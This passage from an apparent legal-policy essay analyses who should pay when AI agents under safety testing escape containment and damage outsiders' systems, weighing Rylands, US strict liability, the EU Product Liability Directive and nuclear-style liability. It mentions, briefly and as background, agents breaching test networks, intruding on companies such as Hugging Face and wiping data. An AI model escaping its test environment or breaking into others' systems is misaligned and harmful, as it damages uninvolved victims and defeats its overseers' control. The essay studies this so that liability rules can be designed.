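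Later English cases have narrowed the rule too much for it to help Elm. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords treated it as protection for rights in land and limited it to extraordinary uses that carry an exceptionally high risk. Elm's complaint concerns data, perhaps on rented machines. It is also hard to say what escaped, since the weights stayed on Alder's servers and only messages crossed the boundary. Australia's High Court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994.

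US courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The Restatement's factors include how likely and how serious the harm is, whether the activity is common, and whether reasonable care could remove the risk. The last factor is a problem for Elm, because Cedar could have removed the risk by closing a connection. OpenAI's breach is a better fit for strict liability, since skilled agents may find flaws that even careful testers would miss. A claimant arguing strict liability has to say that containment can fail despite reasonable care, but to show negligence the same claimant has to say that reasonable care would have worked. Elm could plead both as alternatives, but its expert witnesses might find it hard to support both.

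### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

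A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take account of cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a hacker uses a security flaw in an AI agent to wipe someone's home computer, the manufacturer can't reduce the damages by blaming the hacker. This rule leaves less room for argument than section 449, under which the parties can dispute which hazards made the defendant careless.

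The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

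But only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of data that isn't used for work. Elm is a company, so it can't claim. One of its customers might claim for family photographs that the agent destroyed on Elm's servers, though probably not if a free backup existed. That claim could also fail because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it hasn't placed on the market or put into service. The directive therefore most likely doesn't cover an unreleased model on a test range, and it is even less likely to cover a test in California.

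The directive will therefore matter mainly for released products. Companies harmed by a containment failure in Europe must rely on national negligence law, because the European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### Whether developers should be strictly liable

In *Downwind of the Labs*, Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, compares the escapes to industrial accidents. He points out that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and never accepted the risk of its tests. Unlike a cloud company's customer, the victim of an escaped agent can't choose another supplier or bargain for compensation, which is a good reason to place the cost on whoever chose to run the test.

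Strict liability would also cover the risk that remains after a company has taken every reasonable precaution. In the invented example, the network check leaves a 0.1% chance of a breach per evaluation. If Cedar ran 1,000 evaluations a year, it should expect about one breach a year, costing $2 million. Under negligence the victims would bear that loss, because Cedar had taken reasonable precautions. Under strict liability Cedar or Alder would bear it, and would have a reason to drop any evaluation worth less than the $2,000 it adds in expected damages. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that negligence makes people careful, but only strict liability also makes them consider how often to do something dangerous.

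Strict liability for containment failures could be harmful if it discourages tests with safeguards off, because developers use those tests to learn what a model can do. If any test could make a developer liable, it may run fewer tests, or choose easier ones, and release a model it understands less well. Strict liability could also cover harm from released models, so that skipping a test would not be cheaper, but few proposals would be able to make the liability exactly equal in both cases.

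A more serious concern is that strict liability gives a company less reason to search its records for intrusions, since it must pay for whatever it finds. Several of the 2026 victims learned of the intrusions only because a developer searched its own records and told them. A negligence rule also discourages searching, but under it a careful company can at least benefit from showing its records. Strict liability would need a legal duty to notify victims, and penalties for concealment much larger than the damages.

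It is also unclear who strict liability would cover. Mogull warns that every organisation that gives agents credentials and network access is "standing up its own small chemical plant". A rule covering all of them would make a small shop strictly liable for its booking agent's mistakes, and the case for that is much weaker. Small evaluation vendors might close or be unable to get insurance, which would leave developers to test their own models.

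Nuclear law offers a compromise. International conventions make a plant's operator liable without fault, exclude most claims against its suppliers, require the operator to carry insurance and usually cap its total liability. For AI, a legislature could make the frontier developer strictly liable to outsiders whenever it has a model tested with reduced safeguards, and let it recover from a careless vendor under their contract. Elm could then sue one defendant that can pay, without having to prove which company left the connection open. Elm would still recover very little unless the rule also covered investigation costs and lost sales.
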